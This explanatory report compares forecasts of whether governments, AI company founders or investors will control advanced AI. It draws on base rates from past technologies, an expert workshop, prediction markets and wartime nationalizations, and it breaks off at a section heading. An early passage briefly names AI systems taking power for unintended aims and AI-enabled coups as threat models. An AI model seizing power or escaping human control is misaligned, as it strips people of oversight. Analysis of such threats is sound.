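# Who will control advanced AI: forecasts of government, company and investor control compared

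## What it means to control advanced AI, and who might

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at or above the level of a human expert. The companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, already train the most capable general models. Forecasters, economists, lawyers and AI researchers have published conflicting predictions about who will direct such systems. Some expect national governments to do so, above all those of the United States and China. Others expect it to be the people who run the AI companies, or the investors who own them. Some expect that no human group will stay in charge.

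The three human candidates for control hold different kinds of power. State officials make the law, sign defence contracts, license exports and, in the last resort, command police and soldiers. Founders, chief executives and boards run the companies that hold the models and employ the people who understand them. Investors supply the capital in return for shares, which give them a legal claim on profits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

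The fourth answer covers several outcomes. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that one form of human disempowerment is a group of people using AI to seize power from everybody else. This would be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group takes power illegitimately and uses AI in place of human supporters. Two other outcomes would leave no human group in power. AI systems could take power in pursuit of aims that nobody meant to give them. Or people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without a takeover, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

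Any forecast that names a human winner therefore assumes that AI will do what people want. The LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* states this assumption at the outset, supposing that AI "reliably does what its operators want". Writers who grant this still disagree about whom or what to fear most. Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, an introduction to the risk of concentrated power, reports that some people mostly fear a company chief executive and some a head of state, while others worry more about economic forces that would empower a few people whether or not they sought it.

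### Four decisions

Strictly speaking, control of advanced AI is the power to decide whether to train a model and when to stop, whether to release it, and how it may be used. Release can mean selling access or publishing the model for anyone to download. The terms of use determine which customers can use the model, for what purposes, and what it will refuse to do. Discussions of "who controls AI" usually fail to separate these powers from each other or from the right to receive profits, though someone with a claim on the profits may have no say in training, release or use.

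A government can have one part of control over advanced AI without another. In 2025 eleven forecasters and policy experts met to estimate the chance of a government-led project, which the organisers first had to define. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives their two conditions: the US government decides when training starts and stops, and it acquires the finished model, so that it can choose how to deploy it. The organisers invented two cases that fail this definition, though either could fairly be described as government control of AI. In the first, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and may halt it, but the president never does, and the company deploys the model unhindered. In the second, the government plays no part in training, but the law obliges the company to hand over a copy of any model with, for example, militarily important abilities.

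Developers can deploy a system externally, to customers, or internally, for their own use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A company that never sells access to its best model can still use that model to help design the next one. For a system that can do AI research, this may be the most important use.

### One company, several winners

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 shares, outside investors own 900, or 90%, with one vote each. The founders own the other 100, with about 9.4 votes each, which gives them 940 votes to the investors' 900, or 51% of the total. A law allows the government to block the release of any model it judges dangerous.

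Other companies have similar voting arrangements. If insiders' shares carry *r* votes for every vote on an ordinary share, the insiders keep a majority of the votes with any stake above 1/(1 + *r*) of the company. That threshold is 20% at four votes a share and 9.1% at ten. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) gives the 9.1% figure and reports that ten votes a share was by far the most common ratio among the American companies it studied. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a milder version. Elon Musk owns about 42% of the rights to its cash flow and controls more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026).

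At the invented company, the founders elect the board, and through it they decide whether to train a model. They also choose the customers and the permitted uses. A model is released only if the founders want it released and the government does not object. The government can stop a launch, but it cannot order a training run or direct the model to a task, and nothing in this law prevents the founders from using a blocked model inside the company. If the company pays out $10 billion in profit, the investors receive $9 billion, but the founders' board decides whether and when to pay.

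The split also changes the founders' incentives. A project that destroys $10 billion of the company's value costs the founders $1 billion and the investors $9 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect controllers with small stakes to make worse decisions for this reason, although Adams and Ferreira find the evidence still inconclusive on whether such structures lower firms' value. Investors have some leverage because they can refuse to fund the next training run, but that threat weakens once the company can fund itself.

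Suppose an economist predicts that investors will be the winners from advanced AI because they will receive nine-tenths of the profits. A political scientist predicts that founders will be, because they will decide what the models do and for whom. A lawyer predicts that no dangerous model will reach the public without the state's consent. All three can be right about this company in the same year. Their predictions would contradict one another only if they were about the same decision, and published forecasts often don't say which decision they mean. Timing also makes control harder to judge. As long as the government raises no objection, the company appears to be run by its founders, and an observer can't tell how much the veto matters until someone uses it.

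### Chips, weights and staff

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, a developer gathers a vast amount of text, images and other data and processes it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network, until the model performs well. Staff then refine the model with further training and connect it to the tools and interfaces that make it a product.

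Controlling any of these inputs gives some control over the resulting AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that because chips are physical objects, governments can track them and prevent smuggling, which is much harder with algorithms or data. Governments already use chips as a means of control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) cites the October 2022 US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It also points out that running models for users takes more computing power in total than training them, so whoever controls chips can influence how AI is used as well as how it is built. At the time, most developers rented their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which gave these cloud providers some control alongside developers and governments.

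The weights of a finished model are a computer file, so anyone who gets a copy and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer who has published the weights cannot recall them. The developer therefore controls the model's release and use only as long as the file stays secure.

Staff matter for developing the next model, and they can refuse certain work or resign, taking their knowledge with them. In its discussion of China, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that a nationalized laboratory could fall behind after losing its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computing. A government could quickly seize the chips and weights and still control only the current generation of models. It is less clear how long this obstacle would last, since advanced AI is by definition able to do the researchers'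 work.

### From private control to nationalization

Nationalization means that a government takes ownership of a company or its key assets. Soft nationalization means that it gains control through rules, contracts, security requirements or small stakes, without taking over ownership. Under private control, at the other end of the scale, the company makes the decisions within ordinary law. The Cairo Review divides the range between private control and nationalization into three stages, which the table shows alongside the decisions that would change hands.

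| Point on the scale | What the government can do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Private control | Apply general law and collect taxes | Training, release and use |
| Visibility | Demand reports, inspect computing clusters, test models | Training, release and use, under observation |
| Conditional permission | Hold back a release, restrict who gets access | Most training, and use within the permitted limits |
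| Operational integration | Direct computing capacity, run classified projects, claim priority | Mainly the commercial business |
| Nationalization | Own the company or its key assets | Whatever the government delegates |

The middle three rows are all soft nationalization, and a government can move down them without buying any shares. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) list thirteen groups of measures Washington might use to do this, and expect it to turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. One reader replied that the legal and economic obstacles they describe would disappear if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. One author answered that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control, mainly over uses that affect national security. The two sides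 largely agree about what a determined state could do, but disagree about how alarmed officials will become, and how fast.

Some arrangements are hard to classify by ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a government monopoly on the computing resources needed for frontier training. Private companies would keep their names and shareholders but would be unable to build a competitive model. The 2025 workshop identified five routes to a government-led project: a consortium of laboratories, a single private contractor, a government laboratory, legal compulsion of a company, and nationalization. Only nationalization depends on moving a project from a private laboratory to a government one partway through. According to The Cairo Review, there is little need for formal seizure in China, where the state can already steer companies through model registration, procurement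 and the allocation of computing.

President Trump floated public stakes in leading AI companies in June 2026, after his administration had taken one in the chipmaker Intel. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) shows how readily critics call such stakes nationalization. Yet a government with a tenth of the shares and no special votes would have income but hardly any say, like the investors in the invented company. A licensing office with no shares would have more control. The Cairo Review concludes from a 2026 dispute over an Anthropic model that the contest has moved from ownership to authority over release.

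### Forecasts, scenarios, threat analyses and proposals

Writers on this subject make four kinds of claim. A forecast states what will happen, preferably with a probability and a date. A scenario describes one way it could happen. A threat analysis works out what somebody could do, given the motive and the means. A proposal recommends what should happen. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) similarly sorts studies of the future into those about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a chosen target. Threat analysis belongs with studies of what can happen, but focuses on a hostile actor.

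The 2025 workshop produced forecasts in this sense. Its participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the first system able to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* contains a scenario in which the US government and selected partners gain a monopoly over AI computing, data centers, algorithms and talent. This scenario should not be read as a probability estimate. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous one has occurred, the whole sequence has about a one in three chance of occurring (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

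A threat analysis can be worth acting on even when the threat is very unlikely. If a coup had a 1% chance of success, no forecaster would predict it, but a sensible government would still guard against it. Proposals are weaker guides to the future. They show what some people want badly enough to argue for in public, but they aren't evidence that those people will get it. Ackerman argues for nationalizing the companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while Thierer argues against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

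One work may contain several kinds of claim. Cheng and Katzke predict, without numbers, that American control over AI companies will grow. They also write three scenarios, which they call hypothetical, and decline to recommend any of the measures involved. Citing one of those scenarios as their forecast or advice would therefore be a misreading.

The published answers rest on several kinds of evidence, which cover the four decisions unevenly. Counts of past technologies show how often the US government led their development, and expert panels and prediction markets estimate the probability that it will do so again. Written scenarios and legal analyses describe how a government might gain a say over training, release and use, while threat analyses examine how company leaders or officials might take that power unlawfully. Economic models deal almost entirely with income, and they generally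 assume that courts and states would keep enforcing ownership after AI had taken over most of the work. The case that no human group keeps control comes from arguments about why institutions serve people at all. Company charters and the disputes of 2026 show who decides now, while governments and companies still depend on human staff.

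## What earlier technologies suggest: how often the US government led

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. Forecasters often start from a base rate and adjust it for whatever is unusual about the current case. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives this example, then argues that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable set of past cases.

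Forecasts of who will control advanced AI can draw on precedents, because the US government has led the development of many technologies and left many others to private firms. But it is hard to decide which of these technologies resemble advanced AI. It can reasonably be compared with other very expensive projects, most of which the government led, or with earlier AI models, few of which it led. In the best available data, these two comparisons give answers 55 percentage points apart.

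### Thirty-five American innovations

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compiled those data for the 2025 workshop on a government-led project. Its researchers started from existing lists, such as the research group Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, and removed anything that came wholly or partly from abroad. That left 35 innovations in five groups. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* explains that they then applied the workshop's two-part definition of a government-led project to each one.

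| Comparison group | What qualifies | Government-led share | Why the feature might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many uses and effects across the economy | 40% | Private developers can expect large profits |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | A serious field was explicitly trying to build it | 63% | Uncertain rewards may put private firms off |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | Attracts public and private developers alike |
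| Megaprojects | Cost above 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | Government has more money than any one firm |
| Past AI developments | Historically significant US models with over 1,000 citations | 23% | Private development may continue out of habit |

Most of the government-led projects were consortia of several laboratories or contracts with private firms, and none was a nationalization as the workshop defined it. A simple average across the groups gives a 77% chance that the military or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian department, would run a government-led project.

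The five shares in the table average 52%. IAPS also built a tool that uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then applies the result to advanced AI. If the user weights every group equally, the tool gives a 59% chance of government leadership, but the 90% interval runs from 21% to 88% and so rules out very little. The workshop's panel, which had seen these figures, settled on 34%.

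Megaprojects are the group with the highest share of government leadership, so it matters a lot whether advanced AI counts as one. The threshold, 0.1% of GDP, is now roughly $30 billion. Epoch AI put the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $780 million, far below that. Companies have since built much larger data centres, but those also serve customers, and it isn't obvious how much of their cost to assign to any one model. Whether advanced AI counts as a megaproject can therefore depend on an accounting choice.

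### A lower count and an argument about coding

A separate base-rate study on the EA Forum, an online discussion site, classed 7.7 of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, or 28%, as under US government control. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled the innovations. The counts include fractions because some technologies had several developers. Control meant being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded.

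The forum study's figure is lower partly because its sample includes innovations from other countries, such as nanotechnology and the Standard Model of particle physics. IAPS dropped both because they were not purely American. The US government could hardly have controlled innovations made abroad, so including them lowers the rate. The IAPS selection better fits a forecast that assumes advanced AI first appears in the United States. The forum study also has no separate group for megaprojects or past AI. Its three categories match the other three IAPS groups, so the two counts are not independent evidence.

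The author then split the sample by period and by cost. The government controlled 35% of the innovations from the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% of those from peacetime. It controlled 38% of the projects that would cost more than a billion dollars at the scale of today's economy, and 24% of the cheaper ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they rest on few cases. The 38% represents three projects out of eight. If one of those three were recoded as private, the share would fall to 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper projects.

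In the comments, a reader objected that the study applied "government control" loosely. It scored the airplane at zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War, and the decoding of the human genome at zero, although the US government initiated, directed and largely paid for the Human Genome Project. The author replied that the airplane's relevant inventors were the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The reader answered that, by that reasoning, the government won't control AI either, because the inventors of neural networks worked with minimal government involvement.

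The reader's argument is stronger, because a technology passes through several stages and different people may be in charge at each. The stage that matters for advanced AI is a late one, when somebody has a model that can do AI research. The origins of the underlying idea decades earlier are weak evidence of who will be in charge then. The author accepted that the labels were approximate and suggested that better work would score each stage separately.

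How a study classifies projects also affects which form of government leadership looks most common. In the forum study, contractors completed only 22% of the government-controlled innovations, whereas IAPS found that consortia and contracts were the usual arrangements. Part of the disagreement may come from how they classify the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The forum study counted the project's staff as government employees, while IAPS cites the project as a model of a government-led consortium.

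The 27.5 innovations are a selection of well-known successes, and government control among them peaks around 1945. Even if they were a random draw from history and perfectly coded, a standard 95% interval around 28% would run from about 15% to 47%. Samples like these can show that government leadership is common enough to take seriously and far from universal. But a forecaster can't use them to choose between 30% and 50%, or to separate the effect of war from the effect of cost, since the Manhattan Project was both wartime and expensive.

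### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a new Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The comparison has some merit. American officials in the 1940s feared that Germany would get the bomb first, much as some now fear that China will lead in AI, and in both cases few people knew how to do the work. The original Manhattan Project also shows how much the US government will spend under threat. It cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3% of the country's economic output from 1943 to 1945. The same share today would be about $90 billion a year.

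But nobody could sell an atomic bomb on the open market, so there would have been no project without the government. When the government started one, it had no owners to displace or customers to cut off. Firms built today's AI largely with private money, and they already serve huge markets. A government that wanted the position it held in 1945 would have to outspend and outhire those firms, or take control of what they have. The first option looks hard, since four of the eleven workshop participants remarked that government laboratories are far behind the companies, especially in talent.

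Past AI models are a closer match on this point because private developers paid for most of them. But few of those models had much military value, so the 23% figure for them may understate the government's interest in a system that has more.

### Two wartime takeovers

The United States has also taken control of industries that private firms had already built. It did so twice within eight months during the First World War.

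On 28 December 1917 the government took possession of the railroads. A committee of railway executives had been trying to coordinate wartime traffic, but this shifted revenue from some companies to others, and the committee had no power to compensate the losers. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, President Wilson (1917) gave this as a reason for acting. The takeover included terminals, warehouses and the railroads' own shipping lines, but not street railways. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* counts about 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo took charge. In the proclamation, Wilson (1917) told the companies' directors and officers to carry on as usual until McAdoo ordered otherwise.

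The railroads' owners lost control but kept most of their claim on the profits. U.S. Congress (1918) let the president guarantee each railroad an annual payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government kept any income above that. A railroad needed the president's approval to pay more than its regular dividend or to issue new securities, and he could order it to build extensions. Financial History (2024) puts the total payment at just over $1 billion.

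Congress had limited federal control of the railroads to 21 months after the ratification of a peace treaty. The Senate never ratified one, so Congress had to pass another law to hand the railroads back, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The companies resumed control on 1 March 1920. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that they had been in no hurry because the wartime administration had allowed them higher rates than the peacetime regulator did.

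The government took over the telephone system on 31 July 1918, with much less cause. Janson and Yoo show that Congress granted the power as a precaution, after Wilson promised to use it only if telegraph workers went on strike. He used it six days after signing the resolution. The Post Office was put in charge of the network but had nobody who knew how to run it, so Postmaster General Albert Burleson left the managers of AT&T, the dominant company, in their jobs. In December he handed operations to a board of industry executives. His contract with AT&T preserved its dividend of $8 a share and left the government with the risk of losses. Burleson raised rates by roughly $50 million, but the system still lost money, and the Treasury paid about $13 million to cover the shortfall.

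Burleson had hoped to keep the network permanently. A document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* values AT&T's Bell system at about $1.2 billion and says the public saw the expense of buying the networks in wartime as the main obstacle. By mid-1919 Burleson had few allies left. Customers resented the higher rates, unions had lost bargaining power, and state regulators had lost their say over local prices. The companies lobbied hard for the return of their property and got it back on 31 July 1919, after a year of government control.

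The Navy ran radio during the war but refused to return the industry to the American Marconi Company, which it believed British interests controlled. Janson and Yoo recount that the Navy instead asked General Electric's chief lawyer to form RCA, a new company under guaranteed American control, and that American Marconi exchanged its assets for RCA stock.

AI companies today have more in common with the railroads and AT&T than with the Manhattan Project, because they are working businesses with owners and customers. The railroad and AT&T takeovers show that the US government can gain control of such businesses within weeks, without buying shares, if the existing managers stay and cooperate. But they don't establish a base rate, because both happened in the same war under the same president, and a proper count would have to include the industries Wilson left alone. The owners also did well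 because Congress and Burleson chose to pay them, which oil companies facing expropriation abroad could not count on.

Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined and the network needs little new investment. The telephone system did not meet these conditions. AT&T's vice president told Congress that the company had to "keep on building all the time every day". AI companies meet them even less, which is a good reason to expect trouble if a government tried to run them for years. It gives less reason to expect restraint from a government that wants one model for a short time. Suppose officials took control of a system that met the workshop's threshold, a tenfold speed-up in algorithm research, and gave it back after twelve months, as they did with the telephones. They would have directed about ten years' worth of research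 at the old pace.

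## Probability estimates from expert panels and prediction markets

Historical counts can't show how far advanced AI will depart from its precedents, so some researchers have asked people to judge that directly. The most careful attempt is a 2025 workshop organised by Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of IAPS and reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Its participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%. Public answers to related questions on forecasting websites have ranged from 10% to 78%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions' definitions of control.

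### How the workshop reached 34%

The organisers listed 82 candidates, invited 26 and recruited 11: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Between them, the experts had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory, the intelligence agencies' research arm and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system to speed up algorithm research tenfold, assuming it appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The organisers called this threshold AIR-10. In principle, a test for AIR-10 could give some research teams ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022, give others one week with the new system, and have judges compare the results blind.

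The two-part test for a government-led project is strict, but a project can pass it even if officials don't make the daily technical choices and a contractor keeps a copy of the model. A company could therefore hold the same system as the government.

The three-hour online session followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). After some training in probability, participants studied the question alone and entered a forecast with their reasons. The organisers then showed them everyone's forecasts under pseudonyms, along with the base rates from 35 earlier innovations. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion, participants entered their final estimates, and the organisers averaged them. IDEA is a variant of the older Delphi method, but it doesn't require the group to agree. The organisers preferred it because they thought a consensus on this question would be implausible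 and look falsely certain.

The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The combined figure was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. Each participant gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would give, and the organisers averaged the ends of those ranges. The interval therefore measures how unsure participants were of their own estimates, not how much they disagreed with one another.

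### Five routes, mostly voluntary

Participants also split their estimate among five routes. The reasons in the table are theirs.

| Route | Estimate | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government avoids picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Single private contractor | 9% | The company gets money and some legal protection | Congress may be slow to fund it |
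| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private research of this kind and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for decisive action | The public and lobbyists would probably object |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival's advance could demand a fast response | Companies already want to build the system |

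The two openly coercive routes, nationalization and legal compulsion, make up 7 of the 34 points, about a fifth. Consortia and contracts make up 23, about two-thirds. The panel mostly pictured the government gaining control by coordinating and paying companies.

The share of coercion is probably higher than a fifth, however, because of how the categories work. If officials seized a company before the final training push began, the project would count as a government laboratory. If they seized one of several cooperating companies, it would count as a consortium. If they waited until the model was finished, which two participants thought more likely, it would not count as a government-led project. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the government is to nationalize an AI company in the ordinary sense.

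Participants put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would run a government-led project at 46%. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led AIR-10 project gives about a 16% chance of one under military or intelligence control. The two halves of the panel were further apart on this combined figure, with the experts' averages implying 21% (0.40 × 0.53) and the forecasters' 11% (0.28 × 0.40). Four participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive for such a project, so a security agency would be the natural choice to run it. Others pointed to the Energy Department's supercomputers, or to the foreign researchers whom a military project might exclude. Participants might have given higher estimates if they had seen the historical figure of 77% for military or intelligence leadership, but the organisers had not yet calculated it.

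### Why discussion changed so little

The main argument for a government-led project was competition with China, which three participants raised. Participants gave more arguments against it. Four expected Washington to prefer a supporting role, either because it believes in markets or because it lacks expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three expected the government to acquire a system only after a company had built it and its importance was clear. One doubted that officials would notice AIR-10, because faster algorithm research is less striking than, say, help with building a biological weapon.

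Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the base rates, and those who named a category mentioned megaprojects most often. Most changes were small. Participants' first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9). R² could be this high even if everyone had raised their estimates by the same large amount, but *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that the average shift was small. Participants also did not become more certain. Their average interval widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 points, and the two participants with the lowest final estimates widened theirs considerably.

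The organisers take this as a sign that the question is hard. That seems right, but the format may also have contributed. The main disagreements were about how soon AIR-10 will arrive and how American politics will respond, and no participant could settle either in three hours. People who already knew the arguments had little reason to change their minds when they heard them again. The organisers also note that forecasters and experts barely converged in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger exercise.

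### What the public platforms ask

Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers. On Manifold, people trade with play money, written Ṁ. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. A contract there that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%.

Forecasting questions about a US government takeover of AI differ in what would count. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project, up to the end of 2028. Kalshi's version runs a year longer and requires "operational control", according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). Octagon AI tracks the trading in Kalshi's market. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*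 each require dominant managerial authority over the named company or its leading models.

Other questions use the word "nationalized". CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* shows the forecast from a Manifold question. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* distinguishes total from soft nationalization. Total nationalization includes comprehensive control, such as making all staff federal employees and the government the only legal distributor of the company's products. Soft nationalization requires only two of three kinds of federal oversight, and a permanent government liaison with broad authority inside the company would count as one.

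| Event | Estimate | Participation | Platform or tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% (late 2025) | 82 forecasters | Metaculus |
| US control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | 21% (early 2026) | 88 traders, Ṁ21,000 traded | Manifold |
| US control of Anthropic or its major technologies before 2030 | 23% (April 2026) | 23 traders, Ṁ2,300 traded | Manifold |
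| Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% (mid-2026) | 419 contracts traded | Kalshi, via Octagon AI |
| Total nationalization of any frontier AI company by 2030 | 47% | 9 traders | Manifold |
| A top US AI laboratory nationalized by 2030 | 65% (June 2026) | 39 forecasters | Manifold, via CoinRithm |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier AI company by 2030 | 78% | 9 traders | Manifold |

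The two estimates from the nine-trader market show the effect of wording most clearly, because the platform, deadline and companies are the same. The estimate for soft nationalization is 31 points higher than the one for total nationalization. Three forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) put the soft version at 75%. Another Metaculus question, on a single measure of this kind, gave a 36% chance that the leading researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would be required to hold security clearances before 2028.

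If the risk were the same every year, the different deadlines would explain only part of the gap between Metaculus and Kalshi. Metaculus' 20% over roughly three years would become about 26% over four, but Kalshi traders were at 37% in March 2026 and 40% later. The rest of the gap could come from the wording, news between the forecasts, or different participants.

Manifold's OpenAI question and the workshop's question cover nearly opposite events. Voluntary contracts and consortia supplied most of the panel's 34%, but Manifold's question excludes cases where OpenAI chooses to work with the government. It would count the National Security Agency copying a finished OpenAI model, which the workshop's question would not. It would also count the government forcing OpenAI to close, though that would leave the government with no model. The questions do overlap somewhat, since the person who wrote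 Manifold's Anthropic question leaned towards counting it as control when a trader asked about forcing Anthropic into a federal training project.

Earlier Metaculus questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, produced much lower numbers. In early 2025, 90 forecasters on *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a 10% chance that the group would belong to a government project. A few months earlier, 69 forecasters on a companion question gave a 12% chance that it would belong to a nationalized organization. One would expect the second number to be smaller, since a nationalized laboratory's project is presumably a government project, but differences of two or three points on these sites mean very little.

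### Thin markets and equity stakes

Wording can't explain all of the disagreement. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* describes almost the same event as the 65% question in the table, with a deadline about a year earlier, but its nine traders put it at 23%. Manifold's estimates have also moved in opposite directions. The OpenAI question fell from 37% in late 2024, when it had 67 traders, to 21% by early 2026. It once jumped 15 points when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay predicting a government project. The question about a top laboratory rose from 42% in early 2025 to 65% in June 2026.

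Using real money doesn't make Kalshi's price more reliable when so little is at stake. Its 419 contracts could pay out $419 at most. Octagon AI records that the price fell nine points on 16 April 2026 and regained them two days later, with no news to explain either move. A few small trades would be enough to cause such changes.

Markets on government shareholdings have been even less steady. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had both backed public stakes in AI companies. In early June 2026, after they had done so, the implied chance of a federal stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose 46 points, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. By July, Polymarket's prices on Accrue implied a 16% chance for OpenAI and 20% for Anthropic. Only about $1,000 had been traded on each, out of $95,000 across all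 18 companies.

These contracts pay out on a stake of any size. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta*, which also covers xAI, requires at least 5%, and its seven traders put the probability at 10%. Neither threshold is a good measure of control, since a small holding of ordinary shares brings income but little influence over a company's decisions.

### How well people have forecast AI

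No one can yet score the forecasts of government control because their deadlines haven't passed, but forecasts of AI progress do have a record. Todd (2026) checked eighteen months of these predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

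The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that carried million-dollar rewards. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

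Todd's comparison is about capabilities and revenue, while the workshop's question is largely about what a government will do, so the comparison is not a good reason to trust the workshop's experts, at 40%, over its forecasters, at 28%. Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitics. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, which suggests that slow change in society may be easier to foresee than fast change in the technology.

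Faster progress affects the 34% estimate, but it isn't clear in which direction. Four participants thought an early AIR-10 would leave the government too little time to act, which implies a lower estimate. But rapid advances could also frighten officials into acting sooner. The record gives clearer support for taking the workshop's condition, AIR-10 by 2035, seriously, because it looks more likely now than it would have on the forecasts that Todd scored.

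There is little evidence on how accurate this forecasting method is over such long periods. The organisers cite two studies of the Delphi method's accuracy over years to decades and one study of superforecasters. The superforecaster study covered only slow-moving variables, whereas a government takeover of an AI project would be abrupt.

AI systems may soon supply better estimates than expert panels or prediction markets. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. He also complains that prediction markets cover few topics and are often decided by quirks in their rules. But he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI, and the workshop's question was conditional.

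### The missing questions about investors and insiders

The other 66% of the workshop's estimate covers every future in which the government doesn't both direct the training and acquire the model. These include futures in which a founder decides everything, the government takes a copy the day after training ends, regulators block every release, or the AI escapes human control. The 66% is therefore not a forecast of company control. The organisers didn't ask participants to divide it, so we don't know how much of it represents control by company leaders or by shareholders.

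Prediction markets provide little information about who will control advanced AI, because most of the betting is about products. The Information reported nearly $10 million in wagers on an OpenAI model in a single week, and described other markets on when AGI will arrive and which company will announce it first. Even a correct forecast that Google DeepMind will announce AGI first would leave open whether its head, the executives of its parent company Alphabet or Alphabet's shareholders would decide how to use the system.

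Part of the reason is probably practical, since a market needs an event that a referee can confirm and date. A market could settle whether a president has ordered the seizure of a company, but not whether a chief executive has become freer to ignore the board. Almost nobody has asked the questions that would work, such as whether outside shareholders will remove the head of a leading AI company by 2030, or whether founders will still hold a majority of the votes.

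## Written scenarios in which the government takes charge

Written scenarios try to describe who in Washington would learn what, and which decision would give the government control. The 2025 workshop produced a probability and some reasons for it, but no such account. The two best-known scenarios, from 2024 and 2025, both put officials inside the leading American AI project by 2028. They describe similar routes to that point but differ on who ends up in charge.

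### Aschenbrenner's route to a government project

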